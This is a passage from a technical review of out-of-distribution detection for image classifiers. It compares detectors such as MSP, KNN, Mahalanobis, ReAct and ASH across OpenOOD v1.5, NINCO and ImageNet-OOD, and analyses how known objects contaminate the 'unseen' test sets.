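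Version 1.5 also adds tests that Zhang and colleagues call full-spectrum to the two ImageNet benchmarks. The OOD sets stay the same, but the known-class images now include some with a covariate shift: 10,000 with blur, noise and other corruptions, a set in unusual styles, and a set that other researchers newly collected to match the original. A detector now scores lower if it flags these images as OOD because they look odd. On ImageNet-1K, the near AUROC of most methods fell by more than ten points, so they had probably been detecting style, at least partly.

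## Benchmark comparisons: where near and far scores disagree

A fair comparison of detectors keeps the classifier, test images and tuning procedure the same. Zhang and colleagues did this for 20 post-hoc detectors in OpenOOD v1.5. For each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, they trained ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, three times and averaged the results. The first version of the benchmark used only one run. For ImageNet-1K, they used one pretrained ResNet-50, a larger network from the same family, so those results have no measure of spread across training runs.

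The CIFAR results show that far scores can vary considerably between training runs. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) lists the benchmark's scores for each test set separately. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, the MSP's average AUROC on MNIST is 92.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points between runs. The energy score's FPR95 on MNIST is 25%, with a standard deviation of 13 points. A half-point lead on a far set may therefore reflect only variation between training runs.

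### Do near and far scores rise together?

On ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues found that near AUROC rises roughly in proportion to far AUROC, but more slowly. Of the post-hoc detectors they tested, ASH, which alters the features before scoring them, does best on both groups. It raises far AUROC from the MSP's 85.23% to 95.74%, but near AUROC only from 76.02% to 78.17%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that near detection is harder and that researchers have mostly designed detectors around far sets.

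Across the 19 post-hoc detectors with ImageNet-1K results, the correlation between near and far AUROC is 0.90, but this depends on four weak detectors. Without those four, which score below 65% on the near group, the correlation is about −0.1. Detectors that fail badly tend to fail on both groups, but among the other 15, the far score barely predicts the near score.

MSP and KNN rank in opposite order on the near and far tests. MSP scores 76.02% on near and 85.23% on far, ranking 7th and 15th of 19 detectors. KNN scores 71.10% and 90.18%, ranking 15th and 7th. Yet both average 80.6% across the two groups.

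Averaging over individual test sets gives a different result, because the three far sets then outweigh the two near ones. Park, Jung and colleagues (2026) average this way in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, and KNN comes out a point ahead, at 82.55% against 81.55%. Adding another far set like those in the benchmark would probably widen KNN's lead.

### Which test sets cause the reversals

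The scores that Yahiaoui and colleagues list for ResNet-50 show where the MSP and KNN part ways.

| ImageNet-1K test set | Group | MSP | KNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | near | 72.09% | 62.57% |
| NINCO | near | 79.95% | 79.64% |
| iNaturalist | far | 88.41% | 86.41% |
| Textures | far | 82.43% | 97.09% |
| OpenImage-O | far | 84.86% | 87.04% |

On this network, KNN's lead on the far group comes almost entirely from Textures, a set of close-ups of surfaces. Without that set, the two detectors' far averages are 86.6% and 86.7%. KNN's deficit on the near group comes almost entirely from SSB-hard, which contains unseen ImageNet classes. The two detectors are nearly level on NINCO.

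Other detectors that measure distances between features show the same pattern. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that scores based on centroids, which are average points in feature space, gain a lot on far sets, especially Textures, but consistently lose on SSB-hard. On ResNet-50, a detector that combines centroids with the MSP scored 69.15% on SSB-hard, while the MSP alone scored 72.09%. On DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, the figures were 65.92% and 71.11%.

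On CIFAR-100, nine of the 20 post-hoc detectors, including the MSP, do better on the near group than on the far one. Most of the nine work from the logits or the softmax probabilities.

| CIFAR-100 test set | Group | MSP | KNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | near | 82.07% | 83.34% |
| CIFAR-10 | near | 78.47% | 77.02% |
| Places365 | far | 79.22% | 79.43% |
| SVHN | far | 78.42% | 84.15% |
| Textures | far | 77.32% | 83.66% |
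| MNIST | far | 76.08% | 82.36% |

Tiny ImageNet, a near set, is the easiest of the six for the MSP, and MNIST, a far set, is the hardest. MNIST alone doesn't cause the reversal, because leaving it out would raise the far average only from 77.8% to 78.3%. Textures is also hard for the MSP, and Tiny ImageNet raises the near average. KNN does much better than the MSP on MNIST, house numbers and textures, so its far average is higher than its near average, as expected.

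Handwritten digits can be easy to tell from CIFAR-100 photographs. The version of the Mahalanobis score that combines several layers reaches 98.21% on MNIST, but only 42.27% on Places365 and 43.85% on CIFAR-10, both worse than chance. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports 99.97% on MNIST for a detector built on CLIP, a large model trained on images and text. The digits are hard for the MSP because this classifier's softmax probabilities reflect little of how they differ from the photographs.

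A reversal can also occur on ImageNet-1K, where Zhang and colleagues sorted the sets into near and far by observed difficulty. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) tests ConvNeXtV2-B, a newer convolutional network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. With this model, the MSP scores higher on NINCO, a near set (88.47%), than on Textures, a far set (85.40%).

### What logits and feature distances respond to

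Each logit is a weighted sum of the features. The CIFAR-10 network has 512 features and ten logits, so its features can change along at least 502 independent directions without altering any logit. A detector that uses only logits cannot detect such changes, but one that measures distances between feature vectors can.

This probably explains much of KNN's advantage on Textures. A close-up of a woven surface can activate the features that indicate "basket" and so produce a high softmax probability. But its full pattern of features may still be unlike that of any basket in the training set, because the close-up shows no rim, handle or background.

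An unseen class from SSB-hard may pose the opposite problem. If a classifier trained on many kinds of snake is given an image of a new kind, the image's features can lie very close to those of known snakes, so KNN accepts it. The logits may still be split between two known species, which lowers the MSP. This explanation fits the scores, though neither benchmark tests it directly.

Feature distances can still do well on near sets. On CIFAR-10, KNN has the highest near AUROC of the post-hoc detectors Zhang and colleagues tested, 90.64% compared with 88.03% for the MSP. CIFAR-10 has only ten broad classes, so an unseen object is less likely to fall among the training images of a closely related class.

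Detectors also differ in how they use the length of the feature vector. KNN discards it, whereas longer features generally produce larger logits. Park and colleagues studied its role by dividing the features by a power of their own length:

$$\tilde h = \frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert^{\alpha}}$$

Setting $\alpha=0$ leaves the feature vectors unchanged, and setting $\alpha=1$ scales each one to length one. On CIFAR-10, going from $\alpha=0$ to $\alpha=1$ raised the MSP's AUROC, averaged over all the unseen sets, from 89.83% to 92.01%. On ImageNet-200, the same change lowered the energy score's AUROC from 87.51% to 64.92%, while the MSP's barely changed. Length helps detection for some combinations of detector and dataset and hurts it for others, which is one reason a ranking on CIFAR may not hold on ImageNet.

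### Why the Mahalanobis score fails on near sets

The plain Mahalanobis score does badly on near sets in the benchmark: 58.69% on CIFAR-100 and 55.44% on ImageNet-1K, not far above guessing. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, trace the failure to the way the distance adds up. Write $M_c(h)$ for the squared Mahalanobis distance from the features $h$ to the average of class $c$. It splits into one term for each independent direction $d$ in which the features vary:

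$$M_c(h) = \sum_d \frac{l_d^2}{\lambda_d}$$

Here $l_d$ is how far the image lies from the class average along that direction, and $\lambda_d$ is the variance of the training features along it. Dividing by the variance puts all directions on the same scale, so hundreds of uninformative directions can outweigh the few informative ones.

Ren and colleagues found this when they used CIFAR-100 as the known classes and CIFAR-10 as the unseen ones. Unseen images lay further away than known ones along the 120 directions with the largest variance. Along the remaining directions the average distances were about the same, but those directions contributed a large part of the total. Their proposed correction subtracts the distance to a single background distribution fitted to all the training images without regard to class:

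$$S_{\text{RMah}}(x) = -\min_c \left[ M_c(h) - M_0(h) \right]$$

$$M_0(h) = (h-\mu_0)^\top \Sigma_0^{-1}(h-\mu_0)$$

The background distribution, fitted to the whole training set, has mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$. It is almost identical to the class distributions in directions that do not distinguish the classes, so the two terms nearly cancel there. The relative Mahalanobis score therefore measures how much better the best-fitting class explains the features than the background distribution does.

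Suppose one direction separates two classes whose means are at −5 and +5, each with a variance of 1. The background distribution then has a mean of 0 and a variance of 26. Another 100 directions have the same distribution in both classes and together add about 100 to the distance, with a lot of random variation.

| | Known image at +5 | Unseen image at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Class distance along the useful direction | 0 | 25 |
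| Distance along the other 100 directions | 110 | 80 |
| Plain Mahalanobis distance | 110 | 105 |
| Background distance | 111 | 80 |
| Relative distance | −1 | 25 |

The plain distance wrongly ranks the known image as slightly more unusual than the unseen one. After the subtraction, the unseen image ranks as more unusual by a wide margin.

In Ren and colleagues' experiment, the correction raised AUROC on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 from 74.91% to 81.01%, just above the MSP's 80.14%. With CIFAR-10 as the known set, it raised AUROC by 1.2 points from 88.49%. The correction no longer helped after they fine-tuned a large pretrained transformer on CIFAR-100: the plain score reached 94.42% and the relative score 93.09%. They conjecture that fine-tuning makes most features informative about class, leaving little background to subtract.

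In OpenOOD v1.5 the correction has a much larger effect, which extends to far sets. On ImageNet-1K with ResNet-50, it raises near AUROC from 55.44% to 76.99% and far AUROC from 74.25% to 86.38%. SSB-hard improves from 48.50% to 71.77%, and iNaturalist from 63.67% to 87.24%. Only Textures gets worse, falling from 89.80% to 86.08%, apparently because some of what the subtraction removes as background is information that helps detect textures.

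### How ReAct and ASH alter the features

ReAct and ASH are the two best post-hoc detectors on ImageNet-1K in Zhang and colleagues' results. Both modify each image's features and then compute the energy score from the new logits. The classifier can still use the original features to predict the label.

ReAct clips every feature at a ceiling $c$, usually a high percentile of the values seen on known images:

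$$\tilde h_i = \min(h_i, c)$$

Clipping features at a ceiling lowers the logits of unseen images that score high because of a few abnormally large features. For example, if a class's logit is the sum of three features and the ceiling is 2, a known image with features 1.8, 1.6 and 1.7 has a logit of 5.1 both before and after clipping. An unseen image with features 0.3, 0.2 and 6.0 has a logit of 6.5 before clipping and 2.5 afterwards, so it now scores below the known image.

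ASH sets a chosen percentage of an image's feature activations to zero, starting with the smallest, and then adjusts the rest. One version divides the total from before pruning equally among the remaining activations. Another multiplies them all by a factor that depends on how much of that total the pruning removed. Both versions aim to keep the strong evidence and discard small activations that may be mostly noise.

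How well ASH and ReAct perform depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, ASH has a near AUROC of 75.27% and a far AUROC of 78.49%, both more than 12 points below those of the plain energy score. ReAct does slightly worse than energy on CIFAR-10.

### Why the ranking changes on transformers

Zhang and colleagues also ran the detectors on ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, two vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to one another. Both classify ImageNet-1K more accurately than ResNet-50 does, at about 81% against 76%, but they are not generally better at out-of-distribution detection. The ranking of the detectors also changes drastically between ResNet-50 and the transformers.

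| Detector | ResNet-50 near | ResNet-50 far | ViT-B/16 near | ViT-B/16 far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.02% | 85.23% | 73.52% | 86.04% |
| Energy | 75.89% | 89.47% | 62.41% | 78.98% |
| ReAct | 77.38% | 93.67% | 69.26% | 85.69% |
| ASH | 78.17% | 95.74% | 53.21% | 51.56% |
| KNN | 71.10% | 90.18% | 74.11% | 90.81% |
| Mahalanobis | 55.44% | 74.25% | 79.04% | 92.60% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 76.99% | 86.38% | 80.09% | 92.60% |

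ASH falls from first place to near chance, and the plain Mahalanobis score rises from near chance to almost the top on the near group. KNN overtakes the MSP on the near group too, so the reversal between those two detectors is also specific to ResNet-50. KNN still trails the MSP by 3 points on SSB-hard but now leads by 4 on NINCO.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that detectors such as ASH and ReAct suit convolutional networks because researchers designed them for those networks. ASH and ReAct seem to fail on ViT-B/16 for different reasons. ReAct is 7 points better than energy on both near and far images with ViT-B/16, so clipping helps more there than on ResNet-50. ReAct does poorly because it relies on the energy score, which is 13 points lower on near images with ViT-B/16 than with ResNet-50.

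For ASH, the likely cause is the pruning step. The final features of a ResNet are never negative, because the network replaces negative values with zero, and a small value means that the feature is nearly absent. A transformer's final features can be negative, so pruning the lowest values removes the most negative ones first, and these may carry as much information as large positive ones. In one version of ASH, the total shared among the remaining values can also be close to zero or negative.

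The Mahalanobis score also depends on the network, and using a transformer does not guarantee good results. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) compared two strong transformers on NINCO. The score's FPR95 was 31.3% on one and 58.2% on the other, although the second was the better classifier. The second network's feature vectors varied far more in length than the score's Gaussian model allows. Images with short feature vectors scored as in-distribution whether or not they belonged to a known class.

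Müller and Hein's remedy is to scale every feature vector to length one before fitting the class averages and covariance. This improved the Mahalanobis score consistently across 44 ImageNet models. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) tests 21 post-hoc detectors on a new set of unseen images. On every network, some variant of the Mahalanobis score was the best detector or within 2.3 points of the best. Detectors that reshape activations or weights, such as ASH, formed the weakest group. The ResNet-50 results alone would give the opposite ranking of these two families.

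### Does the choice of tuning images matter?

KNN, ReAct and ASH have settings to choose, while the MSP and both Mahalanobis scores have none. Zhang and colleagues pick the settings that give the best AUROC on the benchmark's tuning images, which come from a near set (Tiny ImageNet) for CIFAR and a far set (OpenImage-O) for ImageNet. The tuning images have different classes from the test images in the same set but are broadly similar to them, so tuning could favour near performance on CIFAR and far performance on ImageNet.

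*Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021) cites two earlier reports of this kind of bias, in which tuning a detector on a set of outliers biased it towards that set. The paper therefore avoids such tuning.

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) provide the most direct recent evidence in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*. They learned the layer weights in a multi-layer Mahalanobis score from one set of unseen images at a time. The weights learned from SSB-hard were distinctly different from those learned from NINCO, even though both are near sets for the same known classes. But a detector that learns a weight for each of four layers can adapt more closely to its tuning images than ReAct, which has a single activation ceiling.

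Park and colleagues' results suggest that a single setting can also affect a detector's score. Their detector, FOLD-R, combines ReAct's clipping with a measure of how sharply the energy score curves around the image's features, and its main setting is the exponent $\alpha$ described above. On ImageNet-1K, it averaged 88.04% with a fixed exponent and 83.85% with one chosen automatically from known images alone. The gap was 2.8 points on CIFAR-100 and almost zero on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200. The 4-point gap on ImageNet-1K is larger than many of the gaps between neighbouring detectors in the benchmark, though the experiment compares two ways of choosing a setting, not two sets of tuning images.

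Tuning can't be the whole explanation for the reversals. On ResNet-50, the plain Mahalanobis score has nothing to tune, yet it scores 48.50% on SSB-hard and 89.80% on Textures. KNN shows the same pattern less strongly. Measuring the remaining effect would require tuning every adjustable detector twice, once on near-like images and once on far-like images, and comparing the two rankings.

### The best results reported in 2026

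Yahiaoui and colleagues compare their detector with earlier ones on the OpenOOD v1.5 test sets. They cluster the training images and record the lowest and highest values of many internal quantities within each cluster. The detector treats a new image as suspect if many of its values fall outside these ranges, or fall far outside them. Because it uses several layers, it can detect unusual shapes or textures that the last layer doesn't capture.

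The table shows the highest post-hoc scores in their comparison. "Boxes" is the best variant of their own method. SCALE, which is related to ASH, rescales the features without pruning them. GEN is computed from the softmax probabilities, and ViM combines the logits with a measure of how far the features deviate from their usual directions of variation.

| Known classes and network | Best near | Best far |
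|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 90.76% (boxes) | 95.15% (boxes) |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 81.31% (GEN) | 88.65% (boxes) |
| ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | 84.84% (SCALE) | 95.07% (boxes) |
| ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50 | 81.36% (SCALE) | 96.53% (SCALE) |
| ImageNet-1K, ViT-B/16 | 82.33% (boxes) | 92.84% (ViM) |

Detectors that do better on far images still do not always do better on near ones. On CIFAR-100, the variant with the best far score is almost 6 points ahead of the relative Mahalanobis score, the best older detector on far images, but its near score of 79.96% is slightly below that of the MSP. On ImageNet-1K, the highest near and far scores come from different detectors on different networks.

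Higher near scores come from networks with more training data. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* reports that the maximum logit averages 86.4% on the two near sets with a ConvNeXtV2-B network. That network was pretrained on ImageNet-21K, from which Vaze and colleagues drew the SSB-hard classes, so it may have already learned to recognise many of the supposedly unseen objects.

Different papers can also report conflicting scores for the same detector on a network with the same name. For energy on ImageNet-1K with ResNet-50, Park and colleagues list an average of 84.03%, while Krumpl and colleagues report 41.68%. The additional category of extreme-OOD images in Krumpl and colleagues' evaluation can't account for the gap, because even a score of zero on it, averaged with energy's 75.89% near and 89.47% far in OpenOOD v1.5, would give 55%. Something else must differ, perhaps the trained weights.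 The plain Mahalanobis score is among the worst detectors on the ResNet-50 that Zhang and colleagues used, but in Krumpl and colleagues' ImageNet comparison it reaches 89.83%, just behind their own detector, which leads with 89.96%.

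## Inspections of the test images: hidden known objects and changes of style

A detection score means little if the "unseen" test images show objects that the classifier knows. For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) inspected 400 random images from each of the test sets commonly used for ImageNet-1K classifiers. They counted an image as OOD only if it contained no object from the 1,000 known classes, even in the background, and they excluded unclear cases.

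Inspection found known objects in 41.6% of the images in SSB-hard, 25.6% in Textures, 4.9% in OpenImage-O and 2.5% in the iNaturalist plants, all of which are sets in OpenOOD v1.5. The percentages were higher for some sets outside the benchmark, at 59.5% for a selection of scenes from Places365, 57.0% for Species (a collection of wildlife photographs) and 53.4% for SSB-easy (the companion to SSB-hard).

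### How known objects get into the test sets

Bitterwolf and colleagues distinguish two kinds of contamination. In categorical contamination, a class in the test set is the same as a known class or falls inside it. For example, SSB includes the rainbow lorikeet and the Places selection includes hayfields, although "lorikeet" and "hay" are ImageNet-1K classes. Filtering by position in the WordNet tree misses some cases. "Police dog" is neither above nor below any other dog class in the tree, but most of its pictures show German shepherds.

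Incidental contamination occurs when an image's class is new but the image also shows a known object, such as a plane in a picture of the sky or a plate beside a table knife. Many of the "striped" images in Textures show zebras. Deleting classes by name can't solve this problem. After an earlier team removed four overlapping classes from Textures, including "honeycombed", Bitterwolf and colleagues still found known objects in 20% of the remaining images.

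Contamination can lower the score of a better classifier. Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of a photograph of an empty desert road with a pole beside it. A vision transformer recognises the pole, which is a known class, with confidence above the threshold, and this counts as a mistake. The weaker ResNet-50 recognises nothing and has low confidence, which counts as a correct rejection. In a picture of a flying fox with oranges behind it, the transformer correctly identifies the oranges, and this also counts as a mistake. ResNet-50 wrongly predicts "squirrel monkey", but its confidence is low enough to count as a correct rejection.

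Removing the contaminated images changes how detectors compare with each other as well as their individual results. On Species, it lowered the transformer's false positive rate by 33.2% with the Mahalanobis score and by 25.6% with the MSP. More than 85% of one strong detector's apparent misses on Species contained a known object.

### What a perfect detector would score on SSB-hard

Suppose a detector ranks every truly unseen image in SSB-hard below every known image, and suppose the contaminated images score like ordinary known ones. A random known image then outscores a truly unseen image every time and a contaminated image half the time. With a contaminated share of $c = 0.416$, the perfect detector gets

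$$\text{AUROC} = (1-c)\times 1 + c\times 0.5 = 0.584 + 0.208 \approx 0.79$$

The threshold that accepts 95% of known images also accepts 95% of the contaminated ones, and none of the rest:

$$\text{FPR95} = c\times 0.95 \approx 0.40$$

The reverse convention, which OpenOOD v1.5 uses, gives a far worse figure. The detector must flag 95% of the whole test set, but only 58.4% of the set is truly unseen. To reach 95%, even a perfect detector must also flag 88% of the contaminated images, and with them 88% of the known images, so its FPR95 would be 88%.

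The 41.6% comes from a sample of at most 400 images and could be off by about 5 points either way, so the AUROC ceiling is somewhere between 77% and 82%.

Published scores exceed this limit. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* lists the best result among 21 post-hoc detectors for each of eight classifiers. The table compares the paper's results for EVA02-L, the most accurate of the eight, with the limits implied by the contamination rates.

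| Test set | Share with known objects | AUROC ceiling | Best AUROC, EVA02-L | FPR95 floor | Best FPR95, EVA02-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 79% | 92.7% | 40% | 33.1% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% | 73% | 92.1% | 51% | 30.0% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 87% | 94.1% | 24% | 21.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 98% | 98.8% | 5% | 5.8% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 99% | 99.8% | 2% | 1.2% |

On SSB-hard, seven of the eight classifiers have an AUROC above 79%, and ResNet-50 has 78.3%. Only EVA02-L has an FPR95 below 40%.

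A score above the ceiling contradicts the assumption that contaminated images score like ordinary known ones. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* also reports results on the cleaned samples that Bitterwolf and colleagues released, which allow a rough estimate of how the contaminated images scored. On the 208 clean images from SSB-hard, the best AUROC for EVA02-L was 94.4%. To reach 92.7% on the full set, a detector must have ranked the contaminated images below known ones in about 90% of comparisons. The assumption probably fails for ResNet-50 too. If clean SSB-hard images are about as hard for it as NINCO, where its best AUROC is 86.5%, it ranked contaminated images below known ones in about two-thirds of comparisons.

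Some of these rejections are understandable. A picture of a table knife with a plate at the edge isn't a typical picture of a plate. EVA02-L was also trained on the labels of ImageNet-21K, the larger database behind SSB-hard, so it may have learned "rainbow lorikeet" and "lorikeet" as separate classes. But under Bitterwolf and colleagues' definition, each such rejection is an error that the benchmark counts as a success. To score above about 79% on SSB-hard, a detector must also reject some images that contain known objects.

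On Textures with ResNet-50, KNN's AUROC of 97.09% is well above the ceiling, while the MSP's 82.43% is below it. By the same arithmetic, KNN must have ranked the contaminated textures below known images in more than 85% of comparisons. Part of KNN's lead over the MSP on the far group may therefore come from flagging close-ups that do contain a known object.

Contamination can also hide the difference between an easy test and a hard one. On the cleaned samples, EVA02-L's best FPR95 is 7.3% for SSB-easy and 24.0% for SSB-hard. On the uncleaned test sets, the figures are 30.0% and 33.1%, so choosing classes by their distance in the tree appears to make little difference. The cleaned samples contain only 151 and 208 images, but the 17-point gap between them is well outside the sampling error.

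### NINCO

Bitterwolf and colleagues concluded that building a clean and difficult test set for ImageNet-1K requires looking at every picture. Their set, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), has 5,879 images in 64 classes. They took 35 of the classes from Species and the rest directly from websites or from other collections, including some of food, scenes and household objects.

They first checked each candidate class against dictionary definitions, biological classifications and Wikipedia, and rejected it if any keyword of a known class could cover it. The Sumatran orangutan failed because the keywords for ImageNet's orangutan class include the plain word "orangutan" as well as the Latin name of the Bornean species. The northern elephant seal passed because biologists do not count it as a sea lion.

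They then inspected every image themselves, with a vision transformer's top five predictions displayed to help them remember the 1,000 known classes. They discarded images that contained any known object, doubtful images, and images in which the new object wasn't visible, such as photographs of animal tracks. The displayed predictions may have introduced a small bias, since a person could more easily overlook a known object that was not among them.

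The table gives the mean FPR95 (lower is better) for a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K and for a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet-1K. FPR95 was computed separately for each of the 64 classes and then averaged, so a class with few pictures counts as much as one with many.

| Detector | Pretrained ViT-B | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 51.9% | 72.4% |
| Energy | 36.9% | 77.9% |
| ReAct | 38.5% | 97.4% |
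| KNN | 62.7% | 77.9% |
| ViM | 32.6% | 78.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 27.5% | 85.9% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 31.2% | 69.5% |
| Relative cosine | 45.0% | 62.1% |

Relative cosine, which compares the direction of an image's features with the average direction for each class, is the best detector on this ResNet-50. The plain Mahalanobis score is the best on the transformer but among the worst on this ResNet-50. The relative Mahalanobis score is more dependable and beats the MSP on most of the classifiers in the study.

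ReAct's 97.4% contrasts with its strong results in OpenOOD v1.5, which also used a ResNet-50. The two networks have different weights, and one classifies 76% of ImageNet images correctly while the other classifies 80%. A detector's rank on a ResNet-50 can therefore depend on how that particular network was trained.

Results also differed widely between classes, which the averages do not show. With the Mahalanobis score, the transformer accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which it tended to take for sea lions, and 91% of cat-faced spiders, which it took for barn spiders. People might make those mistakes too, but it also accepted 84% of doughnuts (as bagels) and 73% of chicken quesadillas (as burritos). The maximum logit improved on the MSP mainly for the easier classes and did not help with the hardest, so the difference between near and far tests also appears within a single near set.

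### Blank images that pass as known

Bitterwolf and colleagues added 17 "unit tests", each with 400 simple synthetic images that any good detector should flag. The images include plain black, white and grey ones, which a real system might receive from a broken or covered camera. A detector fails a test if it accepts more than 10% of the images at the usual threshold.

Several detectors that do well on photographs fail badly here. ViM, Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis each failed more than one test on at least 21 of 26 classifiers. With a ConvNeXt (a convolutional network) trained only on ImageNet-1K, the Mahalanobis score accepted every black, white and grey image, while the MSP accepted none. On the pretrained transformer, the Mahalanobis score rejected all three kinds, but ViM accepted every white image.

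Rates of 0% and 100% are common because the pictures within such a test are nearly identical, so a detector tends to get all of them right or all of them wrong. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the number of failed tests instead of averaging the results. They don't explain the failures. One possible cause is that blank pictures produce short feature vectors. Müller and Hein later found that the Mahalanobis formula can score such vectors as known, whatever the image shows.

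A completely black image is about as far from the training photographs as an image can be, so these failures also show a limit of far-OOD scores. A detector with a high average score on the usual far-OOD test sets may still fail to flag a photo taken with the lens cap on.

### Audits from 2025 and 2026

Some of the "known" test images are also contaminated, because they show no known object. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) describes a new annotation of all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, which serve as the known images in most ImageNet tests. Its annotators left 2,597 of them without a class. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* rechecked these with reverse image search and a language model's descriptions, and required full agreement between annotators. It confirmed 655 as unseen objects, assigned 962 to a known class, and left the other 980 unresolved. One of the 655 shows a Denison barb, a small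 fish that ImageNet labels as an electric ray.

The 655 images are 1.3% of the validation set. By the same reasoning as for SSB-hard, they would lower a perfect detector's AUROC by less than one point, so this fault matters far less than the contamination of the unseen images.

However, the 655 images are extremely hard as a test set of their own. The lowest FPR95 for any combination of the eight classifiers and 21 detectors was 64.4%. EVA02-L's best was 65.0%, compared with 16.9% on NINCO. Much of the difficulty arises because people checking ImageNet's original labels had already mistaken each image for a known class, which makes the set near-OOD by the standard of human error. The images also come from ImageNet itself, so a detector cannot use a change of source to identify them.

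In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) looked for a cruder fault, in which the experimenter calls a class "unseen" although the network trained on it. On a benchmark of scanned documents where memos were such a class, one detector had an AUROC of 32.6%, far below chance. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data, the same detector scored 91.1%. When the network has trained on a supposedly unseen class, a simple classifier with access to the labels separates that class from the known data almost perfectly, while detectors fitted only to known data do poorly. This pattern appeared in only one of 24 standard near and far pairs, CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, and Balachandran attributes that case to the difficulty of the pair. The check is designed to find whole trained classes, so it would not find a known object, such as a plate or zebra, in an occasional test image.

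Similar problems affect object detection, where a network must also locate each object. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) reports objects from known classes in the supposedly unknown images of a detection benchmark. One way to avoid this contamination is to use images other than web photographs. *ICONIC-444* (2026) offers 3.1 million images from a specialised industrial setting as a contamination-free alternative.

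### ImageNet-OOD and the effect of style

Hand-checking removes known objects, but the hand-checked sets NINCO and OpenImage-O draw most or all of their pictures from outside ImageNet, so a detector might respond to the change of source (a covariate shift) instead of the new class. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2024) therefore builds a clean test set from ImageNet-21K, whose pictures were collected in the same way as those in ImageNet-1K.

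They removed the known classes and everything above or below them in the WordNet tree. For example, they removed "frozen dessert" because it includes ice cream. They also removed all living things because these are organized inconsistently in the tree. "Herbivore", for instance, contains pictures of cattle but is not listed above cattle. They then spent 20 hours selecting classes that a person can visually distinguish from the known ones. This step excluded pairs such as viola and violin, and the aqualung, which nearly always appears on a scuba diver. After a final six-hour check, 31,807 images in 637 classes remained.

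The rules make the labels more trustworthy but exclude some of the hardest cases. A set without animals can't test whether a detector flags a new species of spider, and by design it contains no objects that people confuse with known ones.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky ran nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks. The table gives the average AUROC for six of the detectors. The known images in the last column are sketches of ImageNet-1K classes, which a detector of new classes should accept.

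| Detector | ImageNet-1K photographs against OpenImage-O | ImageNet-1K photographs against ImageNet-OOD | Sketches of known classes against ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 46.4% |
| Maximum logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 41.0% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 39.9% |
| ASH | 90.1% | 79.5% | 41.8% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 31.8% |
| KNN | 76.0% | 59.3% | 26.3% |

ASH beats the MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but trails it by 0.3 on ImageNet-OOD, where none of the nine detectors beats the MSP by a full point. Every figure in the last column is below 50%, so all six detectors rank a sketch of a known object as more unusual than a photograph of a new object more than half the time, though the MSP does so least often.

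The drop between the first two columns may occur because ImageNet-OOD removes a style cue that the newer detectors relied on, or because its classes lie closer to the known ones. To separate these explanations, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky compared new objects with known objects in unusual styles (the ImageNet-R collection) at matched distances from the ImageNet-1K photographs, as measured by an independently trained network. At equal distance, energy, ViM and ReAct were all better at flagging the restyled known objects than the new objects, by a statistically significant margin.

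In one example, ResNet-50 identifies a photograph of an ostrich with a confidence of about 100%, and all four detectors rank it above at least 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images. Zooming in on the bird doesn't change the label, and the confidence drops only to 98%. MSP still ranks the zoomed picture above 95.3% of the ImageNet-OOD images, but ViM and ReAct rank it above only about 61%.

Some of this sensitivity doesn't depend on training. An untrained network with random weights has no known classes, so a detector that uses it should score 50% on everything. In tests on five such networks, detectors tended to rank blurred pictures as unseen and noisy ones as known. On ImageNet-OOD they scored near 50%, which suggests that the set contains few such shortcuts.

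The study also explains why a detector can score higher on a benchmark for new classes without making the system safer. When the aim is to catch every image that the classifier will label wrongly, whether its class is new or known, the MSP scores 86.9% on ImageNet-OOD and the maximum logit scores 84.1%. The two rank the new objects almost identically. The maximum logit leads slightly in the earlier table because it gives higher scores to images of known classes that the classifier gets wrong. A benchmark for new classes counts accepting those images as correct, although it lets errors through.

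These results cover only convolutional networks. On NINCO, the Mahalanobis score had about half the MSP's false positive rate with the pretrained transformer, which suggests that the lack of progress over the MSP doesn't extend to every kind of classifier.

### Counting restyled images as known

The full-spectrum test of OpenOOD v1.5 counts restyled pictures of known classes as known. In this test, the MSP's near AUROC on ImageNet-1K falls from 76.02% to 60.79%, and most other detectors also lose more than 10 points. MOS, a training-based detector that sorts the classes into groups and classifies in two steps, falls the least, from 72.85% to 66.17%.

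Zhang and colleagues give two reasons why a detector should not flag restyled pictures of known classes. First, a person sorting pictures of dogs and cars would not call a blurred dog something new. Second, if the system leaves all flagged images unlabelled, flagging blurred dogs wastes any ability the classifier has to recognise them.

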